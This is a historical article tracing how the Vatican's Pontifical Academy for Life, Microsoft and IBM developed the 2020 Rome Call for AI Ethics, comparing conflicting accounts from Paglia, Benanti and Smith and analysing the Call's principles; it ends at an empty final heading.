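# How the Rome Call for AI Ethics began: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia's work with Microsoft and IBM in 2019

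## The academy, the people and the first contacts with Microsoft

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short, voluntary statement of principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, promoted it and signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president at the time, built the partnership. *Tecnologie digitali ed etica* (Paglia, 2021) lists who signed for the other parties: Microsoft's president Brad Smith, IBM's executive vice-president John Kelly III, the FAO's director-general Qu Dongyu, and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for technological innovation.

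The academy dealt mostly with the beginning and end of human life, so it had no obvious reason to work with Microsoft and IBM. The people involved have given several different explanations of how the collaboration began.

### The people

Paglia was a parish priest in Rome long before he ran the academy, and he later sat on an Italian government commission on ageing (Horowitz, 2024, *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*, The New York Times).

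Smith spoke for Microsoft on law and regulation. In *La tecnologia ha bisogno dell'alleanza tra etica, politica e diritto* (2019), an interview with the Vatican's daily newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano, Smith argued that facial recognition needed government rules and that a commercial race to the bottom would be bad for society. In *Tools and Weapons*, a book published the same year, Smith also praised the European Union's data protection law, and Paglia later noted this with interest.

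The third person is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. His father was a mechanical engineer and his mother taught science. Benanti studied engineering at Rome's Sapienza University, found it incomplete, and joined the Franciscans at the end of 1999. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on human enhancement and cyborgs.

Benanti described his approach to technology in *Father Paolo Benanti*, a 2023 episode of Smith's podcast. While Benanti was at Georgetown University, a professor took him to see the highway between Manhattan and Long Island and asked him what he saw. Benanti saw concrete and asphalt. The professor then sent him to read about Robert Moses, the official who planned the road. According to Benanti, Moses's bridges kept public transport off the road and so kept poorer people away. Benanti concluded that every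 artefact shifts power between people, and that ethics should make the shift visible to those who make public decisions. The story of the bridges is best known from the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which Paglia cited in 2021, so the two men were drawing on some of the same literature.

Paglia and Benanti had known each other since Benanti was a boy. Benanti told Smith that Paglia was his parish priest and that he broke some of the parish's windows with a football. In Horowitz's version, they met when Benanti was twelve and his scout troop was doing charity work in Rome. Either way, Benanti did not need an introduction to Paglia when he wanted to interest the academy in AI.

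### Why a bioethics academy took up AI

Pope John Paul II founded the academy in 1994 to study bioethics and the protection of human life. Its members hold a general assembly on a set theme each year. In 2017, well before Smith came to Rome, the theme was human life in a technological age.

The academy received its formal mandate in January 2019, when Pope Francis asked it to study "emerging and converging technologies" in *Humana communitas*, a letter to Paglia marking the academy's 25th anniversary. Paglia has explained that the phrase covers nanotechnology, biotechnology and the cognitive sciences as well as digital technology, and that the word "converging" is important because each field makes the others more powerful. Computers and algorithms allow people to design changes to the genome that nobody could previously have planned, while computer scientists borrow from neuroscience for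 neural networks and look to DNA as a way of storing data. On this view, an academy that already worked on genetics and the brain needed to study algorithms too.

The next general assembly, "Roboethics: Humans, machines and health", met in the Vatican from 25 to 27 February 2019. Francis opened it with an address, *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019). He placed the subject within "global bioethics", which also covers the effects of society and the environment on health and life. He thought the name "artificial intelligence" effective but potentially misleading. He argued that machines do useful chores, but that what they do differs in kind from human knowing and acting, and that people are too quick to credit them with human capacities. He feared that man would be "technologized" when technology ought to be humanized. Paglia repeated this line almost word for word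 and was still using it in 2025.

Two other passages bear more directly on what came later. Francis noted that specialists were debating whether anyone could properly govern algorithms that process huge amounts of data. He also asked believers to work across cultures, with human rights as common ground, to help find "universally shared operational criteria" for national and international decision-makers. He did not mention companies, but a president of the academy who wanted to agree a text with outsiders could cite this address in support.

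The academy was already turning towards technology when Smith met Francis on 13 February 2019 in a private audience (a closed meeting that the pope grants on request). *Humana communitas* predated the audience by five weeks, and the robotics assembly opened only twelve days after it, too soon to have been organised in response. Smith's visit more plausibly explains why the academy chose AI in particular as the theme for the following year's assembly, which is the effect Paglia himself attributed to it in February 2020.

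### From an embassy seminar to a request for a papal meeting

The events that led to the contacts with Microsoft began with a seminar in Rome. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italian Embassy to the Holy See* (2017), Italy's embassy to the Holy See (the central government of the Catholic Church) planned an invitation-only event for 6 July 2017, titled "Artificial Intelligence: an ethical challenge?". Its partner was the Courtyard of the Gentiles, a Vatican forum for conversation between believers and non-believers that was part of Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi's department. The ministry listed Benanti among the speakers, along with the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and the political philosopher Sebastiano Maffettone. Roberto Cingolani, director of the Italian Institute of Technology, was to chair the event, and the education minister was to close it. Bernardoni (2017), writing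 two days before the event, also named Benanti as a speaker.

Benanti almost certainly came to Microsoft's notice through his talk at this event. Horowitz gives no exact date for the talk, but places it at an event on AI ethics that Ravasi organised at the same embassy in the same year. He writes that the talk impressed the Microsoft officials in the audience, who asked to stay in touch. Benanti said on the podcast that one of them, Pier Luigi Dal Pino, came up to him and told him that what he was saying was close to the feeling inside the company. They kept talking, and Benanti found that people at Microsoft were already asking some of the same questions he was.

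The Italian government asked Benanti in 2017 to contribute to its policy papers on AI, and in 2018 he successfully applied for a seat on the commission preparing a national AI strategy. According to Horowitz, he went back to Paglia that same year and told him, "Look, something big is moving." Benanti told Smith that he had said, "Look, we can do something really good", and that Paglia agreed this was the next big thing. He said the two of them began to build a special section within the academy, for which protecting life meant working out how to stay human amid such powerful technology.

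Horowitz writes that soon after that conversation, Benanti's contacts at Microsoft asked him to help arrange a meeting between Smith and the pope. Benanti joined the Vatican side at the audience and translated the technical terms.

On the day of the audience, L'Osservatore Romano reported that the academy had set up a prize with Microsoft for the best doctoral dissertation on AI in the service of human life. This supports the idea that the two institutions had been talking for a while. They must have agreed on the prize beforehand, so Smith's visit cannot have been their first contact.

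### Who approached whom

According to the earliest published account, Paglia took the initiative. L'Osservatore Romano's editor, Andrea Monda, mentioned in passing in a note dated 15 February, *Lettere dal direttore* (2019), that Paglia had invited Smith to the Vatican. Monda had been in the room when Smith met the pope. His newspaper had already described the academy as the promoter of that meeting.

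A year later, Paglia gave the opposite account. At a press conference on 25 February 2020, three days before the signing, he said that Microsoft had asked the academy for a meeting of this kind and that IBM and other multinationals had followed (Raviart, 2020, *Intelligenza artificiale*, Vatican News). L'Osservatore Romano, reporting on the same press conference, quoted him as saying of Smith, "He asked to see me." In Paglia's paraphrase, Smith said that Microsoft had enormous potential for progress and an equally terrible potential to damage what is human, that it employed engineers and almost nobody trained in ethics, and that it wanted the academy as a travelling companion that would keep its full freedom.

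Yet ten days earlier the academy had described the Call rather differently. In a paid page in the newspaper La Repubblica, the Pontifical Academy for Life (2020) presented itself as the promoter of a document asking technology companies for an ethical commitment, and Microsoft and IBM as the companies that had taken up the challenge. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since the advertisement was about the document and Paglia was talking about the first conversation. But a reader of the advertisement would have thought that the Church approached the companies, while a journalist at the press conference would have thought the opposite.

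Paglia has told variations of the second version ever since. In his 2021 article he wrote of requests from several parties who research and produce digital systems, without singling any out. In a 2024 interview with La Repubblica (Rociola, 2024), he said that Smith visited him in Rome in 2019 to find out whether the Church could support Microsoft's work. He recalled Smith saying that the company had some 50,000 engineers at its headquarters, none of whom had a clear idea where the machine's action ended and the human being's began. Paglia said he then introduced Smith to the pope. In February 2025 he told Vatican News (Allaire, 2025) that "Bill Gates's successor" had approached him personally and asked him to take part in all of the company's work. An English article from Vatican News that month described Smith as seeking "the Church's help", and Il Sussidiario quoted Paglia telling much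 the same story on Italian television.

The accounts given over five years agree that Smith came, that he was worried, and that he had plenty of engineers but nobody to ask about ethics. The details are less reliable. Smith never succeeded Gates as chief executive (Steve Ballmer did, followed by Satya Nadella), and the 2025 interview also dates the signing of the Call to January 2020 instead of February. Smith's request seems to have grown, from a companion who keeps a certain distance to a participant in everything the company does.

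Benanti's account begins earlier and at a lower level, with himself and Microsoft's staff. He gave this account to Smith in person in 2023, and Smith did not correct him.

All of these accounts can be true if they describe different steps. Dal Pino approached Benanti in 2017, Benanti took the subject to Paglia in 2018, and Microsoft's people then asked Benanti for help in reaching the pope. Paglia, as head of the academy, invited Smith, who came in February 2019 and asked for the Church's help. On this reading, the request came through Benanti and the invitation from Paglia, as is usual for such visits, which would explain both "Paglia invited him" and "he asked to see me". Smith may also have written to Paglia directly while Microsoft was in contact with Benanti, but the record can be explained without a second approach.

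The doctoral prize shows that not everything began with Smith's visit, although Paglia's later interviews leave that impression. In January 2018, more than a year before he met Smith, Francis sent the World Economic Forum a message on the need to put AI and robotics at the service of humanity, which he later quoted in his address to the robotics assembly. Yet Paglia told Rociola that Francis began to take an interest in AI at the time of Smith's visit.

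Each man's version also suits him. In Paglia's, Microsoft approached the academy, which was useful to him in the week of the signing because it would mean the academy had not gone looking for corporate partners. Benanti's version gives him an indispensable role. This doesn't show that either man is wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence for each step.

| Step | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
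| Benanti speaks at the embassy, July 2017 | Advance notices from the Italian Foreign Ministry and Bernardoni, plus Benanti's own recollection |
| Dal Pino approaches Benanti | Benanti alone, six years later; Horowitz mentions only unnamed Microsoft officials |
| Benanti takes AI to Paglia | Benanti alone, in two wordings; the year 2018 comes only from Horowitz |
| Microsoft staff ask for a papal meeting | Horowitz, who names no source; probably Benanti |
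| Paglia invites Smith | L'Osservatore Romano, within two days of the meeting |
| Smith asks for help | Paglia, from 2020 onwards; L'Osservatore Romano's editor had the same impression in the room in 2019 |

The last row is better supported than it might look. Monda wrote at the time that Smith sounded almost afraid when he told Francis about machines that could make decisions, and that he was asking for help and looking for a friendly and authoritative voice. This makes the private conversation that Paglia describes easy to believe, but doesn't confirm it, because Smith was speaking to the pope and not to Paglia.

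The evidence in the middle rows is the weakest, and most of Benanti's claim to have started things depends on it. The claim is consistent with his later position, since by February 2020 he was a member of the academy and sat beside Paglia at the press conference to explain the ethics of algorithms. But the accounts of the Dal Pino encounter and the 2018 conversation with Paglia still depend on his word.

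## The 2019 meetings with Microsoft and IBM

The evidence is much better from 13 February 2019, because several journalists covered Smith's visit and one of them was in the room with the pope.

### The audience of 13 February

Smith and a Microsoft delegation arrived at the Vatican at 2:30 p.m., according to Aleteia's *Pope Francis and president of Microsoft discuss AI* (2019). They met Paglia, then the pope, and Benanti then led them on a tour of the Vatican Apostolic Library. Francis received them in the lobby of the Domus Sanctae Marthae, the guesthouse where he lived, and they talked for 30 minutes, the Jesuit magazine America (2019) reported. A Reuters story published in The Star, *Pope discusses ethics of artificial intelligence with Microsoft chief* (2019), gives about the same length.

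Besides Francis and Smith, the people known to have attended are Paglia, Benanti and Andrea Monda of L'Osservatore Romano. The reports don't name the rest of Microsoft's delegation.

In a brief official statement, Alessandro Gisotti, interim director of the Vatican press office, told reporters that Smith had discussed AI "at the service of the common good" and activities to bridge the digital divide, the gap between people with access to digital technology and people without it. Aleteia reports that Smith discussed the digital divide with Paglia instead. He may well have raised it with both men.

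Monda's note in L'Osservatore Romano gives a fuller account. Smith told first Paglia and then the pope that the world needed a "human voice". America quotes him as adding that he meant a voice "like that of the church". Francis answered that this voice should rescue words in danger of dropping out of the dictionary, such as tenderness, caress and fraternity. Smith remarked that everyone was now connected and alone, and that states were turning inwards just as technology linked them. Both men put their hopes in the young. Smith described young engineers at Microsoft who build devices that tell blind people what is in front of them, and Francis said that young people surprise their elders when given concrete projects. Smith also insisted that ethics was not optional, because human beings are moral beings.

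Monda's column is the closest thing to a transcript, but it is short, he edited the Vatican's own newspaper, and he was more interested in the mood than in the business. The column doesn't mention principles for companies or a text for anyone to sign.

Five years later, Benanti told Horowitz that Francis did not at first realise what Microsoft did. He said the pope warmed up when Smith pulled one of Francis's speeches on social media out of his pocket, with the passages that concerned him highlighted. According to Benanti, Francis preferred to talk less about the technology and more about what he could do to protect the vulnerable. The speech may have been that year's papal message for World Communications Day, which was about online communities. Monda used that message as the starting point for his interview with Smith the same day.

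The claim that Benanti translated the technical terms also depends on what he told Horowitz. Associated Press' *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar* (2024) describes him doing this for the pope in general, but connects it with a 2023 meeting between Francis and Smith. He could easily have done it at both meetings. He was certainly at the Vatican on the day of the 2019 meeting, since he led the library tour and Smith tagged him, Paglia and the academy in a tweet, which Dobush reproduced in *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope* (2019).

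In 2024, Smith told The Washington Post that as he was leaving, Francis held his wrist and urged him, "Keep your humanity." Monda did not record the remark, though it would have suited his column. It is consistent with Smith's tweet that he had spent the afternoon discussing "why we must always put humanity first". The Post also reports that Paglia showed Smith the Sistine Chapel and drawings by Galileo before the audience, whereas L'Osservatore Romano reports that Smith admired Galileo's manuscripts in the library after it. The order matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on details that first appeared in 2024.

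### What Smith told L'Osservatore Romano

Smith's interview with L'Osservatore Romano is the best evidence of what he thought at the time, because it gives his answers at length. He began with the railways, saying that societies had to manage and eventually regulate the inventions of the steam age, and he expected the same for AI. He argued that even a broom can be used to sweep a floor or hit somebody over the head, and that the more powerful a tool is, the more good or harm it can do. He concluded that AI needed a combination of stronger ethical principles, new laws, training in new skills and even labour market reform.

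Smith's main example was facial recognition. The same technology can sort a person's photographs, help reunite families, or threaten privacy and freedom of expression. Smith thought that companies building it therefore have a greater responsibility, but that their good intentions would not be enough. Without rules, a company that refuses to sell its product for a harmful use can lose the sale to a less scrupulous competitor. He warned of a commercial race to the bottom in which companies have to choose between social responsibility and market success. He wanted the law to set minimum responsibilities for all of them while leaving room for healthy competition. He also wanted elected representatives to balance public safety with democratic freedoms, and feared that the problems would be much harder to control after five years of inaction.

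This is a good argument for legislation, but it supports a voluntary pledge less well, because a company that signs a pledge accepts limits that its competitors can ignore. The race to the bottom therefore continues among those who haven't signed. Smith did not propose a pledge in the interview.

He asked governments to make public datasets widely available for machine learning, which would also have helped Microsoft and other companies training AI models. He wanted them to support techniques that let systems use personal data without identifying the people it belongs to.

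Smith conceded that the people who build AI may know better than most how it works without knowing what role it should play in society. Paglia later remembered him putting this more strongly, saying that his company was full of engineers but had nobody to consult on ethics. Smith said that governments, academics, businesses and civil society should work out AI's role in society. He did not give the Church a separate part in this, although he had just spoken to the pope about its voice.

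He also described Microsoft's training schemes in Italy, which are probably what the official statement meant by activities to bridge the digital divide. One of them, Ambizione Italia, was meant to reach more than two million young people, students and workers by 2020 and to train more than 500,000 of them. Microsoft and an Italian charity, Fondazione Mondo Digitale, also planned to teach 250,000 secondary school pupils about AI.

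### The thesis prize

The day's concrete result was the prize for doctoral theses that the academy and Microsoft had already agreed on. Associated Press (2019) led its story with the prize. Smith and Paglia told Francis about it during the audience.

The winner would receive 6,000 euros and an invitation to Microsoft's headquarters, and would present the thesis at the academy's general assembly in February 2020. The runner-up would receive 4,000 euros. According to America, candidates had to complete their doctorates between 1 September 2018 and 30 October 2019; Aleteia gives 31 October as the last day.

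Smith promised to come to that assembly, which was to be about AI. Aleteia reports instead that he promised to attend the robotics workshop later that month. He may have accepted both invitations, but the academy later mentioned only the 2020 assembly in its plans.

Nobody seems to have announced a joint declaration. None of the accounts of the visit by America, Aleteia, Dobush and L'Osservatore Romano mentions one, signed or planned. Paglia later told the Spanish-language Periódico Avenida that the idea of an ethical, educational and legal charter arose in 2019 from Smith's approach to him. If that's right, the idea probably took shape after the audience.

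It is unclear whether the academy awarded the prize. The winner was due to speak in Rome in the last week of February 2020, but the academy named no winner when it advertised that week's events in La Repubblica. L'Osservatore Romano's report on the press conference of 25 February doesn't mention the prize.

### The journey of September 2019

Seven months after Smith's visit, Paglia went to see Microsoft and IBM in the United States. The academy announced the trip in a press release dated 2 September, which appears on Paglia's website as *Archbishop Paglia visits USA From September 2nd. Meetings with Microsoft and IBM* (2019). An article published at the same time in L'Osservatore Romano (2019) follows the release so closely that the two hardly count as separate sources. Both describe the trip as preparation for the 2020 assembly. Paglia had only just left when they were published, so they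 describe what was planned.

| Date | Place | What the academy planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September | Loyola Marymount University, Los Angeles | A talk to students on global bioethics |
| 5 September | Microsoft, Redmond | Meetings with the heads of research and development departments on AI and the common good; Smith in the afternoon |
| 9 September | IBM, New York City | A discussion of ethics in the age of AI; a meeting with the leaders of P-TECH, a school programme |
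| 10 September | IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, Yorktown Heights | Innovation, the use of AI on humanity's great challenges, and responsibility for data |

Four priests were to accompany Paglia. Benanti and Carlo Casalone were members of the academy, and Andrea Ciucci coordinated its secretariat. Lucio Ruiz, the only one from outside the academy, was secretary of the Vatican's communications department, which publishes L'Osservatore Romano and Vatican News.

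IBM planned to have senior people at Yorktown Heights, including John Kelly III, who would later sign the Call; Dario Gil, the director of research; and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer. IBM also wanted to show its visitors P-TECH, which, according to L'Osservatore Romano, involved students from 18 countries.

Paglia's speech in Los Angeles, *Pope Francis and the Crucial Importance of Catholic Bioethics* (2019), helps to explain why he thought such visits were part of his job. He told his Catholic audience that talking to people who don't share the Church's beliefs "does not mean that we are abandoning Catholic orthodoxy". He wanted the academy to become a meeting place for experts, including people whose views it needed to know better, and he repeated Francis's call for ethical criteria that people of different cultures could share. He was also fairly gloomy about technology,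 saying that it had once defended people from nature but that people now had to defend nature from it.

In his greeting, Paglia described his itinerary as "Here with you today and on Thursday with Microsoft in Seattle." He didn't mention IBM, although the academy had announced two days with the company the day before. This suggests that he thought of Microsoft as the main appointment, though a greeting is weak evidence.

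Later accounts confirm that the trip took place. Loyola Marymount University (2019) reported that Paglia gave a lunchtime address on 3 September, met science and engineering faculty, and was on his way to Seattle to see Smith. Kelly confirmed the IBM visit in a Reuters interview on the day of the signing, published in The Business Standard as *Pope to endorse principles on AI ethics with Microsoft, IBM*. He said that Vatican officials had met IBM at a research centre in the United States in September and were worried about AI displacing jobs. The Washington Post also mentions official trips by Paglia to Microsoft's headquarters and to IBM's offices in New York.

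These later accounts don't confirm that every member of the delegation travelled, that Gil and Montgomery attended, or that the P-TECH meeting took place. They also don't describe what Paglia and Smith discussed in Redmond, which is a more serious gap because the trip may have been about more than the assembly. *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (McCormick, Wall Street Journal, 2020) reported that IBM and Microsoft both hosted representatives of the academy and gave it feedback while it was creating the document. The article doesn't date the feedback, but September 2019 is the most likely date, because it is the only time both companies are known to have hosted the academy before the signing.

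### How IBM came in

IBM first appears in the academy's press release of 2 September 2019, when it was already closely involved in the project. The academy had invited the company to send a delegation to the 2020 assembly, and IBM had set aside two days for the visitors. Companies don't usually arrange such a programme quickly, so the two sides must have been in touch for some time. Reports of Smith's visit in February mention only Microsoft. If Paglia was right that IBM came after Microsoft, the academy and IBM probably first made contact in the six and a half months between that visit and the press release.

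At the press conference of 25 February 2020, Paglia said that after Smith's request, similar ones had come from "the president of IBM", Google, Huawei and others, according to L'Osservatore Romano. He didn't name the president or give a date.

He had said much the same ten days earlier. In the La Repubblica advertisement that presented the academy as the promoter, the Pontifical Academy for Life also quoted him as saying that "it was the companies that called us", and he immediately went on to mention Microsoft and IBM. The advertisement therefore contains both versions of who approached whom, and it differs less from the press conference than its opening lines suggest.

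IBM's Kelly told Reuters that the initiative grew out of concerns Francis had raised more than a year earlier, chiefly whether AI would be available to everyone or would widen the gap between the haves and the have-nots. He told McCormick that this was the first time he knew of that the Vatican had "invited a big tech company—and follow-on tech companies—to sign on". In the Catholic press, America's 2020 report on the press conference also said that the academy had invited the leaders of Microsoft and IBM to sign. Gulf Coast Catholic's *Technology Needs an Ethical Guiding Light, Speakers Say* repeated this three years later.

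These statements are compatible if IBM asked for a conversation and the academy later asked IBM for a signature. Kelly's phrase about "follow-on" companies gives some support to Paglia's order of events, in which one company came first and others followed. But Kelly was talking about the invitation to sign. He neither confirmed nor denied that IBM's president had written or telephoned beforehand, so Paglia is the only source for the claim that IBM made the first move.

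IBM's entry is much less well documented than Microsoft's. Nobody has described a first meeting like the one between Dal Pino and Benanti, and IBM's later statements don't explain how the company and the academy met. In *A call for ethical use of artificial intelligence*, an article for the Boston Globe, Kelly (2020) wanted leaders of all the great religions, along with companies and governments, to join the effort. IBM (2023) described the Call simply as a pledge signed in 2020. Gil explained the motive in January 2023, when he said that the industry needed "all the help we can get" to keep AI in line with human values.

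IBM could also have come into contact with Vatican officials independently of Microsoft, through negotiations with the Bambino Gesù Children's Hospital in Rome, which belongs to the Holy See. In the week of the signing, IBM announced a deal with the hospital to develop technology for diagnosing and treating brain tumours faster. The Reuters story contains no evidence that the negotiations led to such contact.

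### Google and Huawei

Google and Huawei did not sign the Call in February 2020. Paglia told The Washington Post in 2024 that Huawei had asked to join and that the academy had refused, "because we don't really know what the [people in charge there] think". This supports his earlier remark that Huawei had been interested, although he may have been describing two different requests, one to talk, in or before 2020, and another, perhaps later, to sign the Call.

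The only evidence of Google's request is Paglia's mention of the company at the press conference. He didn't say who at Google had contacted him or what came of the request, so it could have been anything from a formal approach to an informal remark at a conference.

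## How the text was written and signed

By September 2019 the academy was talking to Microsoft and IBM, the two companies that would sign the Call. Most of the text was probably written between then and February 2020. The participants have each described the writing in only a few sentences, and none names an author.

### Who drafted it

Paglia dates the idea of an ethical, educational and legal charter to 2019. Benanti gives no date. He told Smith that after his conversations with Pier Luigi Dal Pino, he began to think "with Microsoft and other people" about a manifesto for a humanistic approach to technology. "And then we start to draft this idea", he said, without explaining who "we" were. Later in the conversation he said that he, Paglia and others in contact with Francis had tried to express the pope's concerns in the Call. The group seems to include Microsoft in the first remark but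 only people around the pope in the second. Smith called Benanti one of the Call's creators.

McCormick writes that the academy drafted the text and that IBM and Microsoft commented on it. In his 2021 article, Paglia gave the participants more equal roles. He described the text as joint work, in which they agreed on shared points of reference and looked for language that everyone could understand.

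The accounts are consistent if Benanti and his colleagues at the academy wrote the text and the companies sent comments. This is the most likely arrangement, but it is still a guess. It is unclear from the accounts who wrote the text, whether either company supplied any wording, or what changes Microsoft and IBM asked the academy to make. Without a draft to compare with the final version, there is no way to measure the companies' influence.

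It is also unclear when the participants settled the text. Shortly before the signing, Ofcs.report, an Italian news site, referred to months of work on it. The three areas of ethics, education and law were in place by 15 February 2020, the date of the Pontifical Academy for Life's paid advertisement for the event. The principles may have changed late in the drafting. Paglia gave Ofcs.report a list of terms that matches the final principles in content and order, except that it has "accountability" as well as "responsibility". He may have had an earlier draft in mind or been speaking imprecisely.

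### Why a short, open document

The Call is about 1,500 words long. At the press conference of 25 February, Paglia told journalists that it was "not an official text of the Academy" but a document of shared commitments that the academy had proposed (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly*, 2020). He wanted the first signatures to start a movement that public institutions, NGOs and other companies could join. Benanti also spoke there and described the Call as "an open structure".

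This form let a company sign without endorsing Catholic teaching, and the academy did not have to treat a text agreed with companies as its own doctrine. The name served the same purpose. Benanti said in an interview with Tews (2025), in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that they chose "Rome Call" over "Vatican Call" because they wanted something non-denominational that everyone could accept as a minimum.

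The drafters used human rights as the common language. Paglia explained in 2021 that people with different religions and cultures can agree on human rights even when they disagree about what justifies them, and that rights don't need to be as detailed as legal rules. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) accordingly cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three times and never mentions God or the Church. It does borrow the phrase "our common home" from Francis, who often used it for the planet.

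### The three chapters

After an introduction, the Call has chapters headed "Ethics", "Education" and "Rights". Paglia and Francis both called the subject of the last chapter "law". The Italian word *diritto* can mean "right" or "law", which probably explains the difference.

The ethics chapter requires technological progress to include every human being without discrimination, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. The Rome Call also requires that people know when they are interacting with a machine, and it forbids using AI to exploit others, especially the most vulnerable.

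In the education chapter, the signatories call for curricula that combine the humanities, science and technology. They want older people to have lifelong learning and access to offline services during the digital transition. They also mention remote working for people with limited mobility and technological support for people with cognitive disabilities.

In the chapter on rights, the signatories raise the possibility of a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision as well as its purpose. They also want new forms of regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights. Their only example is facial recognition, which was also Smith's main example when he spoke to L'Osservatore Romano in 2019. But the wording is cautious. The signatories "must think about" explanation, and regulation "must be encouraged". The chapter also lists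 those who should reach a consensus on the principles for AI: politicians, UN agencies and other intergovernmental bodies, researchers, universities and NGOs. The list omits companies, although two signed the document.

The six principles come at the end of this chapter. In the sentence introducing them, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the ethical use of AI as the principles define it. This is the closest the text comes to a joint commitment, and it refers to the principles, not the more detailed requirements in the chapters.

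### The six principles and the companies' own

Two years earlier, Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) had listed the company's own six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. IBM had three Principles for Trust and Transparency, which covered the purpose of AI, the ownership of data, and transparency.

| The Call, 2020 | Definition in the Call | Microsoft, 2018 | IBM, same period |
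| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | AI systems must in principle be explainable | Transparency | New technology must be transparent and explainable |
| Inclusion | The needs of all human beings must count, so that everyone can benefit and have the best possible conditions to express themselves and develop | Inclusivity | No direct match |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency | Accountability | No direct match |
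| Impartiality | Nobody should create bias or act on it, so as to safeguard fairness and human dignity | Fairness | No direct match |
| Reliability | AI systems must be able to work reliably | Reliability and safety | No direct match |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Privacy and security | Data and insights belong to their creator (a partial match) |

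Every principle in the Call has a counterpart on Microsoft's list, and four of the six have the same or a very similar name. The main omission from the Call is safety, which Microsoft pairs with reliability. The Call uses "responsibility" where Microsoft uses "accountability", but *responsabilità* is the usual Italian word for both, so the difference may come from translation.

The wording also matches closely. Microsoft's *AI is built on trust* says "people who design and deploy AI systems" must be accountable for how those systems operate, and the Call addresses its principle of responsibility to "those who design and deploy" AI. The phrase was common in the industry, so the match does not show that it was copied from Microsoft. IBM, for example, wrote of how companies "design and deploy new technologies" in its corporate responsibility report for 2017.

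IBM's list has less in common with the six principles. Its first principle, that AI should augment human expertise and not replace it, does resemble a passage in the Call's introduction, where the signatories want technology to support human beings "rather than gradually" replace them. The Call leaves out IBM's principle that data belong to their creator and refers to privacy only in general terms.

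Microsoft may also have influenced the Call's three chapters. Smith had told L'Osservatore Romano a year earlier that AI needed stronger ethical principles, new laws and training in new skills, which roughly matches the Call's division into ethics, law and education. This supports Paglia's statement that the idea of such a charter arose from Smith approaching him. But anyone planning a document on AI and society might have chosen the same headings.

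The Call's additions to the companies' lists are mostly in its chapters: protection for the weak and underprivileged, care for the environment, sustainable food systems, and provision for older people. Smith told Benanti in 2023 that he valued the Call's concern for the poorest and for the planet, and that not every set of AI principles includes the planet.

These passages also contain the best evidence that the academy itself helped write the Call. The Call warns in its introduction that AI can influence people's "mental and interpersonal habits", and says in its education chapter that people should work for the good of the community even when they gain nothing by it. Both ideas appear in very similar words in the address that Francis prepared for the day of the signing and in Paglia's 2021 article. Paglia could have been borrowing from the Call by then, but the address and the Call came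 out on the same day. It is likely that the same people worked on both, or at least that whoever wrote one had seen the other.

The academy could have written the six principles as well as the chapters, without drawing on anything by Microsoft. Many similar lists existed by 2020. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019 and found that they were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Paglia cited their review in 2021. He also wrote that the Call's principles were in line with European Union documents, and found it interesting that large American companies could accept them. The EU's expert group had published guidelines in 2019 that covered transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability and the environment.

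The definitions are short, and some explain very little. The Call defines reliability as the ability to work reliably, which is circular. In the Fortune article *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, Kahn (2020) pointed out that researchers disagree about how to measure reliability. He also noted that the Call leaves open whether AI must be explainable to its makers, its users or the people it affects, and that some of the most effective systems are very hard for anyone to interpret.

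The Pontifical Academy for Life later answered part of this in a brochure, *Rome Call for AI Ethic*, which states each principle more plainly. It says that AI systems must be "understandable to all" and that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. These two principles are clearer than in the text the companies signed, but the one on reliability, "AI must be reliable", is no improvement. The brochure's version of transparency is also much more demanding, since the signed text required only that systems be explainable "in principle".

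### Algorethics

"Algor-ethics", usually written "algorethics", is the only term in the Call with a known author. Paglia traced it to Benanti's 2018 book *Oracoli*, so Benanti was using the word before Smith met the pope. Francis had adopted it by November 2019, when he used it in an address to a congress on protecting children online.

Benanti explained the idea at the press conference. He argued that earlier industrial revolutions replaced muscle power and manual work, but AI can replace human decisions. It can predict who will repay a loan much more accurately than a bank manager can, yet the most effective algorithms are often the ones people understand least. Because machines choose according to numerical values rather than between good and evil as humans do, he said, people who want machines to support them "need a way to make good and bad evaluations computable" by expressing ethical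 values as numbers.

The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics* quotes two examples he gave later, a machine that can refuse somebody a bank loan and one that can affect a person's constitutional rights in court. He said such a machine has to do more than execute code and must have the relevant moral values in a form it can process.

Somebody has to choose which numbers an algorithm should aim for. A bank that wants its algorithm to be impartial could aim to approve the same proportion of applicants in two groups, or to wrongly refuse the same proportion of those who would have repaid. An algorithm that meets one target can miss the other. Computer scientists can program either, but deciding which is fairer is an ethical question.

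Benanti seems to have been aware of this. In the same speech he warned that turning human problems into statistics and equations creates the illusion that computers can solve them. This warning is in tension with his wish to make good and bad computable. The two are consistent if he meant that people should make the moral judgement and then build it into the machine as a limit, but he did not say so.

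Francis gave "algorethics" a broader meaning in his address for the signing, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2020). He described it as a new discipline that would ensure a "competent and shared review" of how people bring technology into their lives, which is a task more for institutions than for programmers. The Call uses "algorethics" to mean simply the ethical use of AI according to the six principles, and recommends "ethics by design", which means considering ethics from the start of an algorithm's development. Microsoft and IBM could therefore sign without committing themselves to Benanti's more ambitious project of turning moral values into numbers.

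### The assembly and the signing

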